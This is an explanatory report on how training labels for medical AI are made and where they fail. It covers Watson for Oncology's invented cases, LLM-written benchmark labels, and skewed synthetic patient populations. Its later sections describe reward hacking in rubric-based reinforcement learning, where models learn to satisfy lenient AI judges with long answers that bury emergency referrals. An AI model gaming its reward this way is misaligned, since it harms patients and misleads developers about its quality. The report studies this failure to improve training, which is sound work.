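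Adding more real patients' cases would not have supplied the missing outcomes, because the program learned the doctors' preferred treatment for those patients too. Suppose two real patients had the same recorded facts and the doctors preferred surgery for both. If one died within months and the other lived for ten years, the two training cases would still be identical. Scientific American reported that the training did not teach Watson to base its advice on whether patients lived or died. In 2017, five years after the hospital had promised an outcome-based system, the development team still had not connected the program's choices with outcomes but planned to, according to Targeted Oncology.

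Norden's proposed fixes mostly addressed the first two faults. He suggested adding more cases that reflected how the hospital actually treated patients, with statisticians setting the minimum number. Alternatively, IBM could base the advice on standard guidelines and mark where the hospital's approach differed. Either change might have prevented some of the errors he listed, but neither would have shown whether the hospital's preferences were good for patients. He was more hopeful that a partnership with Cota could show this. Cota compares cancer patients with a database of how earlier patients were treated. Norden later joined the company, and said the joint product was meant to show doctors which treatments had worked best for particular types of patient.

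### How well the defence holds up

Memorial Sloan Kettering's main argument for using invented patients was that standards of care change so fast that historical records become outdated. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead Watson trainer, told STAT that guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of one conference presentation. This is a real problem, because a hospital has no long-term outcomes of its own for a treatment that new, and its old records show doctors choosing the previous treatment.

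But the doctors could have replaced outdated treatment choices without inventing patients, by taking a real patient from 2010 and recording what they would recommend now. Invented cases also go out of date unless somebody rewrites them. Kris admitted that updating Watson had "been a struggle", because the doctors had to put in new literature and new cases each time. Norden complained that the program was slow to adapt. According to the Chinese study, the hospital's oncologists checked and updated their version every one to two months, which is much faster than waiting for survival data but slower than the change Kris described.

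The hospital also argued that invented cases let Watson include a wider range of treatments than its own patients had received. This is a strength in principle, because a doctor can write a case about a rare combination of cancer and other illness without waiting for such a patient. But somebody has to think of the combination, and the bevacizumab error suggests that the training missed some. Doctors also have the least experience with rare combinations, so their labels for those cases are likely to be the least reliable.

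Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher, told STAT he wanted proof that the invented patients resembled real ones. The hospital said they represented groups of its actual patients. With only 106 ovarian cancer cases, it would be difficult to represent typical patients accurately and also cover rare ones.

Seidman accepted that the training contained the hospital's bias, which he called "very unapologetic". He defended it because it rested on vast experience, which he considered the next best thing to randomised trials. He added that the doctors followed clinical evidence where it existed. Where they relied on trials, their labels carried some information about outcomes, even for an invented patient.

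Experience is a weaker substitute, since even a doctor who has treated thousands of people never sees the counterfactual outcomes. Nor did the program have the whole hospital's experience behind it. Nigam Shah, also of Stanford, objected that users believed they were getting the consensus of all of Sloan Kettering when they were getting that of a small subset. The total was a couple of dozen doctors, according to Scientific American, which fits Norden's figure of one or two for each cancer. (The bladder session had three, so his figure may not have applied to every cancer.)

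The hospital's doctors had also treated mostly affluent American patients. Oncologists at a Danish hospital dropped the program after agreeing with it in only about a third of cases, and complained that it gave too much weight to American studies. In South Korea, the treatment it recommended most often for breast cancer wasn't covered by national insurance. The Danish disagreement shows that the program's advice depended on whose preferences it had learned, but not whether the program or the oncologists were right.

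Seidman's argument is strongest for hospitals without specialists. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no oncologists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Their patients would otherwise have relied on generalists with little or no cancer training, so following the preferences of New York specialists may well have been an improvement. This account comes from Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at the Thai hospital whose company owned most of UB Songdo, and it includes no data on patient outcomes.

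IBM's own defence was less consistent. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, told STAT that the amount of data, from patient cases and millions of articles, removed any bias. That can't be true of Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations came from its trainers, and IBM later claimed that she had meant Watson in general. As late as 2018, John Kelly, the IBM executive responsible for Watson, said publicly that it had taken in all of the hospital's data on past patients and their results.

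The reply that the bevacizumab advice came from testing is partly reasonable, since developers run tests to find errors and the hospital stressed that the treating doctor makes the final decision. But IBM was already selling the program when Norden presented the example, and doctors without specialist training were the least likely to notice a mistake.

### The end of the product

IBM called STAT's 2018 report "not an accurate or timely representation", as Morris (2018) reported in *Fortune*. The company pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers. These additions addressed part of Norden's criticism.

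In August 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or reduced their Watson cancer projects, according to WRAL TechWire. Kelly replied that IBM's three cancer tools together were in use at 230 hospitals and health organisations and had reached 84,000 patients. In the same statement, which appears in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018), he also cited research and feedback from doctors as proof that the tools improved decisions. The number of patients reached measures how widely hospitals used the tools, not whether those patients did better. Seidman had acknowledged in 2017 that somebody still needed to compare the outcomes of Watson's plans with those of doctors working alone, and that his team was only beginning to think about designing such a trial.

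IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology by July 2021, according to Lohr's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021). It had discontinued a related product, Watson for Genomics, at the end of 2020. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* instead reports that the system was absorbed when IBM sold Watson Health to a private equity firm in 2022. Both accounts could be right if IBM stopped offering the program and later sold what remained with the rest of the division.

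## Do synthetic cases and AI-written labels take the annotator out?

Doctors had to write the cases of Watson's invented patients. A language model can now write thousands of such cases, with an answer for each, without a doctor stating any preference. But the answers still reflect human judgement, usually that of the people who wrote the text the developer gave the model and the much larger body of text it learned from earlier.

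### From drug leaflet to exam question

RxQA, the set of leaflet-based exam questions mentioned earlier, shows the usual procedure. Its makers wanted to test how well AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, reasons about medicines. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) and Kaul and Khurshid describe the main steps:

1. The makers gave official American and British drug information to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. For each drug it wrote five short questions and three longer ones, with one answer marked as correct.
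2. Gemini received the same drug information again, together with the question. One prompt asked whether the marked answer was correct, and another asked whether any of the other answers was correct too.
3. The makers kept 600 questions that Gemini could answer correctly only with the drug information in front of it.
4. Pharmacists revised the questions.

*TxAgent* (2025) introduced TreatmentPC, a set of 456 questions built from the properties of drugs that the FDA approved in 2024. Pharmacists didn't review the questions.

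The questions contain the language model's judgement as well as the judgement already in the leaflet or guideline. The model determines what the patient looks like, which facts become questions, and what to conclude when the source doesn't mention something. The third step makes sense for testing whether a system can use a leaflet, but it adds a further slant, because other medical literature may contradict the leaflet on some of the questions that Gemini got wrong without it.

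The second step can catch copying mistakes, such as a dose that differs from the source. It can't catch mistakes in the source itself, because an accurate copy of a wrong statement still matches the source. Suppose 5% of the statements in a source are wrong and a developer accurately turns each one into a question. A perfect check against the source would pass every question, and 5% of the answers would still be wrong.

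A dataset can also take on one school of thought from its source. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) presents psychological case descriptions that language models generated from a single cognitive theory. The paper warns that models trained on these cases would inherit the theory's assumptions and the generators' writing habits, and it advises against using the cases to train systems that support decisions about patients.

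### The ivacaftor question

Kaul and Khurshid tested whether RxQA's two correctness checks would pass a wrong answer. They started from a published report about a 28-year-old woman with chronic pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) who didn't drink alcohol and had been admitted to hospital nine times in a year. Genetic tests found a change in one copy of her CFTR gene, which is involved in cystic fibrosis, but nobody knew whether the change mattered. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that acts on the CFTR protein, and the pancreatitis resolved. Weak evidence from earlier research had linked perhaps 30–40% of unexplained pancreatitis to CFTR.

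Kaul and Khurshid turned this into a multiple-choice question about how useful ivacaftor would be for her. They consider "effective, with low certainty" the correct answer, but they marked "ineffective" as correct and ran both checks with the drug's official leaflet. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed the wrong answer both times, as did two newer Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Flash's explanation was that the leaflet covers cystic fibrosis patients with certain genetic changes and hers was not on the list, so the drug would not work. But a use may be missing from a leaflet because nobody has run the trials needed for approval.

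Kaul and Khurshid ran two follow-up tests to find the source of the error. In the first, they attached the case report and asked Gemini the question, and it answered "effective, with low certainty". In the second, they attached the same documents but asked about an invented patient, a 42-year-old man with a normal CFTR gene whose pancreatitis was probably due to heavy drinking. Gemini correctly answered "ineffective", so the favourable report hadn't made it recommend the drug to everyone. They conclude that the error came from the text Gemini had to treat as ground truth, not from its ability to reason.

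That conclusion is plausible, but the tests don't fully isolate the effect of the text. The follow-ups asked Gemini to answer the question, while the original checks asked it to confirm an answer already given. The case report also described the same patient as the question (although the prompt presented her as someone else), so it nearly gave the answer. In another test, Kaul and Khurshid replaced ivacaftor with a three-drug combination whose leaflet does list her genetic change as responsive in laboratory tests. Gemini still accepted "ineffective" as the answer. The right answer is less certain for the combination, but this suggests that the model itself tends to treat unapproved uses as ineffective.

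This is one constructed question based on one case report. It wasn't part of RxQA, whose pharmacists might have caught it, and the woman could have recovered for another reason. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that the example is borderline, but reply that any such example has to be, since it needs published evidence absent from both the leaflet and the model's training. The example shows that the checks can pass a wrong answer, but not how often they do.

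### How many AI-written labels were wrong in MedCalc-Bench?

Researchers have measured the error rate of the labels in MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which a model reads a patient's case and works out one of 55 medical scores, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale for level of consciousness. The cases come from published reports of real patients, but software produced the labels. GPT-3.5 matched cases to suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts calculated the results.

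Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test cases in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, compared each label with the patient's text and the published scoring rule. It flagged 279 labels (26.6%) as likely errors.
2. Gemini recomputed the scores without seeing the original labels. This suggested that at least 286 of the originals (27.3%) were wrong, either because they were more than 5% off or because the text didn't allow the score to be computed. The two stages agree closely, but the same model carried out both, so it may have made the same mistakes twice.
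3. Three physicians worked out 50 scores, chosen from the cases where the old and new labels differed most. The original labels agreed with the physicians in 10 of the 50 cases and the new ones in 37.

The physicians disagreed with 80% of the original labels they reviewed, but those were among the most doubtful in the test set. Ye and colleagues estimate that about 19.8% of all the original labels in the set are wrong, generously assuming that every label the second stage didn't flag was correct. They estimate an error rate of at most 9.2% for the new labels.

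In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. One script counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice, and another question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Some questions had no single right answer because the rule had changed. For example, older American guidance multiplied large doses of methadone by 12 to get the equivalent dose of morphine, while the current guidance multiplies them by 4.7.

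Most of these errors were mistakes in reading or calculation, which can be found by carefully checking against the patient's text and the scoring rule. That check couldn't have shown that a published score is bad at predicting which patients will get worse.

Ye and colleagues also measured how the labels affect a model trained on them. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases, rewarding answers that matched the label. One copy learned from the original labels and the other from the new ones. On 887 test cases, the copy trained on the new labels scored 71.4% and the other 62.6%.

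However, the test used the new labels as its reference standard, and these came from the same Gemini procedure, so the second copy would have had an advantage even if the new labels were no more accurate than the old ones. The physicians' review suggests that at least part of the improvement is real, and the experiment shows that changing only the labels can change what a model learns.

### Who the generated patients are

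When a language model invents patients, it also determines how common each disease is and who has it. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had two models write 36,000 short cases about American patients with 18 conditions, and compared the patients with published statistics. The share of Black patients was too high by a median of 44 percentage points with OpenAI's o3-mini and 31 points with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study had found a median of 15 points for GPT-4, so the newer reasoning models did no better, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed slightly. In the reasoning that Docking and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 called a disease "more prevalent in" a group without using actual figures.

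In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in heart and circulatory disease. 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients were male, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4o did better overall, but 93% of its heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% in the United States.

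Reviewing the cases one at a time is unlikely to reveal the problem, since any one man with heart failure is plausible. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four models fill in a depression questionnaire for people of specified backgrounds. Of the simulated people with raised scores, 97.3% met a formal diagnostic rule about which symptoms must be present. But 18.2% of all the simulated people reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. Keough's mix of backgrounds didn't match the population, but average scores were also too high in every group with a national figure for comparison. The clinicians who found the synthetic liver-cancer records plausible also judged them one at a time, so their ratings couldn't rule out this kind of error.

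Developers sometimes distort the mix on purpose. *MedSynth* (2025) contains five invented consultations for each of 2,000 diagnosis codes, although the commonest codes appear in more than 100 times as many insurance claims as the rarest of the 2,000. This stops common diseases from dominating the data, and does little harm if the model only has to turn a conversation into a note. It matters more for diagnosis. Suppose a symptom occurs in 30% of patients with a common disease and 90% of patients with a disease 100 times rarer. If the training set has equally many cases of both, a model learns that a patient with the symptom has the rare disease with probability

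0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

With the real frequencies, the probability is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3 × 100) = 2.9%

Developers can correct the frequencies if they have reliable figures. *SynGP500* (2025), a set of invented general-practice notes, weights its cases to match the reasons Australians see their doctors.

### AI judges as annotators

When developers train a model on an AI judge's grades, the judge is the annotator, and answers with errors it habitually misses get good labels. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, across eight designs, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with one fact removed. If a developer trained on such grades, a note that left out when to seek emergency care could count as a good example. People can at least audit a fixed set of AI-made labels, whereas a judge that grades answers throughout training gives the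 model repeated chances to exploit the judge's errors.

Developers have trained several clinical models on judges' scores. These models improved on benchmarks, and in two reports clinicians also rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. But Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective study among them that used clinical measures independent of the judge to isolate the effect of replacing clinician-made training labels with AI-made ones. The closest was ClinAlign, which compared physician-revised rubrics with automatically drafted ones, but only on benchmarks.

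They propose a matched comparison for any developer who claims that AI labels can replace clinicians' labels without material loss. The developer would train one model on clinicians' labels and another on AI labels, keeping the base model, cases, number of labels, training method, computing power and test conditions the same. Before the test, the developer would set a non-inferiority margin, the largest clinically acceptable loss in performance. Ye and colleagues' experiment had a similar design, but AI produced both sets of training labels and the test labels. A hospital that buys a finished model can't train the matching version, so it would have to compare the model with current care, which wouldn't show the effect of the labels.

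Even a successful matched comparison would show only that AI labels are about as good as clinicians' labels on whatever the test measures. If the test uses other clinicians' ratings of written answers, it still does not measure patients' outcomes.

An extreme experiment shows what can happen when nobody checks AI-written labels. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays, then trained a new copy on the first model's reports, and so on for four generations. The share of reports that declared "no acute findings" when a serious abnormality was present rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The X-rays were the same each time, so the decline came from the labels. The figures for individual diseases are less consistent. Detection of collapsed lungs fell sharply in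 one analysis, but in another the last model reported them in 95% of images. Hospitals are unlikely to discard every human-written report, and in related experiments mixing in real data slowed the decline, though adding more synthetic data didn't prevent it.

### What synthetic cases do well

Synthetic cases are most useful for diseases with few or no recorded patients. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a model called RaDaR on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones, which language models had written from databases of rare diseases and their symptoms. They also trained smaller models on different mixtures of the two and tested them on cases of real patients. A model trained only on synthetic cases included the right diagnosis in its top five 39.08% of the time, compared with 37.58%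 for one trained only on real cases. Adding synthetic cases to real ones helped most for diseases with no real training cases, where accuracy rose by 7.31 percentage points.

This is good evidence because the test diagnoses came from real patients rather than from the databases behind the synthetic cases. However, the training set omits nearly 2,000 rare diseases because the databases lacked recorded symptoms for them. In a randomised trial on written cases, doctors who could use RaDaR as well as the internet diagnosed 49% correctly, against 28% for doctors with the internet alone. But the doctors with RaDaR were highly confident in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, against 27% for the other group. Chen and colleagues haven't tested whether patients do better when doctors use RaDaR.

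Synthetic cases also protect patients' privacy. A case written from a leaflet doesn't require anyone's medical record, so developers can publish it and hospitals can share it freely.

Some answers can also be checked without anyone's opinion. If a drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram, a child who weighs 20 kg needs 300 mg, and a simple program can confirm the arithmetic for any number of invented children. But the program itself can contain errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026), a separate audit of that benchmark, found and fixed more than 20 errors in its calculators. Giving models the scoring rule raised their accuracy from about 52% to 81–85%, so the benchmark had largely been testing recall of formulas. Checking the multiplication also doesn't show whether 15 mg per kilogram is the best dose for the child.

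### Patients simulated from real records

Synthetic cases also include patients that software simulates from real medical records. *Validating methods for inferring co-occurring diseases* calls this approach data-driven, in contrast to knowledge-driven generation from literature and expert opinion. If the original records include outcomes, the simulated patients can carry information about them.

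They also tend to preserve the frequency of diseases better. In *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), a model trained on health records produced a population in which 0.7% had HIV, close to the 0.8% in the real data. In *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* (2026), Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues simulated patients from the records of nearly a million people with diabetes in Andalusia. Models trained only on the simulated patients predicted which real patients would develop chronic kidney disease about as well as models trained on the real records. Standard quality measures still missed some inconsistencies between the sexes. Privacy is less certain than with cases written from leaflets, and *Leveraging Synthetic Clinical Data for Validation and Operational Readiness in Clinical Trials* warns that simulating records doesn't by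 itself make them anonymous.

Preserving the effects of treatment is harder. Many generators produce a patient's characteristics, treatment and survival together, which can let information about survival influence the choice of treatment. A drug may then look more or less effective in the simulated data than in the original records. *OncoSynth* (Ciora, Welzel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating the three in the order they occur, basing treatment on the patient's characteristics and survival on both. Using registry records of 37,128 lung cancer and 17,046 breast cancer patients, it reduced the error in average treatment effects by up to 66% compared with other generators.

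Ciora and colleagues measured that error against estimates from the original records, not against a randomised trial. In the lung cancer records, patients who received radiotherapy survived a median of 12 months, compared with 7 months for the others. But the radiotherapy patients were also younger and more likely to have had chemotherapy (89.8% versus 70.0%). A faithful simulation reproduces those differences too, so an analyst still has to work out how much of the longer survival was due to radiotherapy.

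## What does training on clinicians' preferences and rubrics reward?

People who consult a medical chatbot usually need a few paragraphs of advice, and there is no single correct version to use as a label. Developers can instead train a language model on judgements of its answers. A clinician picks the better of two answers, or writes criteria for an AI judge to apply. Either way, training rewards the model for how its answers read to the judge, regardless of what happens to patients who follow them.

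### From comparisons to a score

Preference training usually has two steps, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains. Developers first collect pairs of answers, record which answer an annotator prefers in each pair, and use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a single score. They then have the language model write many answers and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring ones more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

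The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula. If two answers to the same question have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(an annotator prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

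Suppose 100 clinicians compare two answers about a new prescription, and 75 prefer answer A to answer B. A's best-fitting score is then ln(75/25) = 1.10 higher than B's. If 60 of 100 clinicians prefer B to a third answer, C, B's score is ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher than C's. A's score is therefore about 1.5 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that 82% of clinicians would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

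This calculation uses only the clinicians' choices. If patients who followed A's advice did worse than patients who followed B's, the scores would still differ by 1.10, and training would still push the model towards answers like A.

The scores also have no fixed zero. Scores of 2.1 and 1.0 fit the annotators' choices as well as −8.9 and −10.0, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. Annotators would probably prefer a higher-scoring answer to a lower-scoring one, but both answers could be wrong.

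The formula also assumes that annotators rank answers consistently, that one number can capture everything they care about, and that it doesn't matter which annotator made the choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that these assumptions often fail. When a single number scores the whole answer, a clearer layout can make up for a weaker recommendation.

### Why clinicians prefer one answer to another

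*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who typed in their own questions and compared answers from two randomly chosen models. The study used the preferences to rank 12 models, not to train one, but preference training uses the same kind of label.

Clinicians explained their choice in only 153 cases. About a third of the explanations concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians can care about accuracy and still choose for another reason when both answers look correct, but a reward model trained on those choices learns to reward whatever decided them. Answers with more bold text were more likely to win, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote them. The preferred answers were also longer (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804), though length had no clear effect once the analysis included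 the other features. Formatting had little effect on the overall ranking of the models.

Half of the comparisons took 55 seconds or less, which leaves little time to check an unfamiliar claim. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians could prefer answers that are persuasive but incorrect. One clinician who had asked about a microscope image wrote that both answers were wrong and that one had misidentified brain tissue as liver. The website lets users choose "neither", but if a developer forced a choice, the less inaccurate answer would become the preferred example.

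Developers can ask annotators a narrower question, such as which of two answers is more factually accurate. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model trained on such comparisons, and its developers also explored giving the model guidelines to check facts against. This should reduce the influence of style, but the model's judgments of accuracy still depend on what the annotators know and what the guidelines contain.

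### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric makes the judge's standards explicit. In the usual form of rubric training, an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = (total points of the criteria met) / (total of all positive points)

Criteria for unwanted behaviour carry negative points, and the developer limits the result to between 0 and 1.

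Suppose someone with crushing chest pain asks what to do, and a hypothetical rubric has seven criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services now | 8 | Yes | No |
| Don't drive yourself | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Note when the pain started | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Have a list of your medicines ready | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Arrange a follow-up visit | 3 | No | Yes |
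| Eat less salt | 3 | No | Yes |
| Stop smoking | 3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | 26 | 17/26 = 65% | 18/26 = 69% |

The long answer gets the higher reward even though it doesn't tell the patient to call for help. The rubric's writer gave that instruction more points than any other item, but three pieces of general advice are together worth more.

### Where HealthBench's criteria come from

HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric benchmark, contains 5,000 conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of them from physicians' specifications, and the developers filtered them for realism. Then 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in total according to National Law Review's *HealthBench* article, or about ten per conversation. In an example on UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench* page, an answer about starting insulin earns 5 points for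 explaining why the patient needs it. The benchmark also has 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, for critical behaviour such as emergency referrals.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a consensus criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, though most cases had only two graders. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Disagreement was more common when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, but not when the medical question was uncertain. Including that information might therefore make the labels more consistent, although physicians could still agree on a wrong label.

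*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people chose the criteria and their weights without a stated rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. It instead generates rubrics automatically from guidelines.

Physicians who write criteria may rely heavily on guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark with 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 criteria. They traced about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of actual practice, care follows guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time.

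Kaul and Khurshid suggest that clinicians who grade abstract cases may defer to documents instead of using their full expertise. The comparison is suggestive, but one percentage is the share of written criteria that have a source, and the other is the share of care that follows recommendations. A physician can write a criterion straight from a guideline and still have good reasons to depart from it with a particular patient. Some departures are mistakes or outdated habits. But Kaul and Khurshid cite a study in which doctors followed guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which suggests that at least some departures are deliberate.

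If the 86% figure is roughly right, training on such criteria mostly rewards a model for reproducing guidelines, including their gaps. A guideline-based rubric could have given points to the plan that raised the furosemide dose for the 87-year-old woman with swollen feet.

### When the judge gives credit by mistake

Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. It can happen when the AI judge gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions. They used language-model-generated rubrics from RubricHub. They trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

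At regular intervals, the researchers listed the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit. They then had three leading models of the time check the same answers, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. The share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% during training under the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge.

Both judges made similar mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required statement without making it, or covered the right topic without making the right claim. These errors also affected performance on HealthBench, where the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the other judge kept improving.

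Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require outside judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers dropped without the rubric. The drop was smallest within 100 training steps of when the three-model panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But the panel scored answers against the same rubrics, so this method can't reveal what the rubrics leave out.

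### When the rubric itself is the problem

Even the model trained with the strong judge beat the original model only when their answers were compared using the rubric. The three leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. It's easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. HealthBench's physician-written criteria have a similar but smaller imbalance (76.1% against 22.5%). Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved that this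 imbalance caused the decline, and they trained only one model in each setting.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a more specific explanation, that the weighted sum lets easy criteria compensate for a missed decision. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept the consensus criteria out of training.

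Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and the same AI judge applied them. A developer who reported only coverage would have reported an improvement. Two AI judges that compared the answers without a rubric also preferred the original model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in 94%.

The trained model wrote answers four times as long. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one that the referral should not be buried in text. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising a call to 911.

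To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it, and recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference. An answer that lost its main advice but named an extra item could therefore score higher than the original. A model can easily mention hydration, but it may not reliably do the clinical reasoning needed to decide whether a baby needs a hospital, so training favours the mention when both earn similar rewards.

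### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria and giving points only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. In the chest pain example, the first four criteria could form one group worth 17 points and the last three another worth 9. The short answer would still get 65%, but the long one would drop from 69% to 35%. Advice about noting the time or listing medicines would earn nothing unless the answer also told the patient to call for help.

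The full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as failing the group if the answer delays urgent care. The researchers compared ProRubric with simpler changes, training each version three times.

| Training of the 4B model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
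| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, reversed about a third of the fall, which is good evidence that the weighted sum partly caused it. Asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric, so avoiding separate rewards for each criterion may matter more than strict grouping.

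Every version trained on rubric rewards scored well below the original model on appropriateness. The points for different groups are still added together, so extra material still raises the total, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the original model's. The original model also had an advantage on appropriateness because its cautious answers avoided some failures, though they left out much of the content needed to meet the other criteria.

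A simpler method, training the model to imitate example answers supplied with RubricHub, did better than ProRubric on the medical measures. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and scored slightly higher on HealthBench. However, it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, while accuracy hardly changed with ProRubric.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by penalizing unnecessary text. An AI judge checks each sentence of an answer, and precision is the share of sentences that are both correct and needed to meet the rubric. The reward combines precision with coverage so that a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other. In HealthBench comparisons judged by GPT-5.4, a model trained with the ordinary reward beat the original model 22.1% of the time, and one trained with the new reward beat it 74.1% of the time. The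 rubric still determines which sentences count as necessary, so a sentence about something the rubric's writer forgot could lower the reward.

All of these experiments used AI models for scoring and compared one measure derived from expert or AI opinion with another. They show that training can raise a rubric score while moving a model away from what the experts meant. As Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured harm to patients. A parent might give up on an 11,000-character answer before reaching the advice to see a doctor, or might read that advice and follow it. The trained models were small, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the effect could differ in size in the largest commercial systems.

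### ClinAlign: physicians revise the rubrics

Better rubrics might reduce the problem at its source. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and they were unanimous in 55.2% of cases. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria to fit the majority's choice. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked them, and they repeated this until they agreed.

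The work took 632 hours, or about five and a half minutes per question for all the voting, revising and checking. That is quick for physician-reviewed data, but it leaves hardly enough time to look up the evidence behind a dozen criteria.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the draft rubrics and on the versions physicians had revised. Its HealthBench score rose from 40.6 to 46.9 with the drafts and to 51.0 with the revisions. On a separate test of safety and ethics, the model trained on the drafts scored higher, at 85.3 against 81.7. The drafts already reflected physicians' votes, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would do without any input from clinicians.

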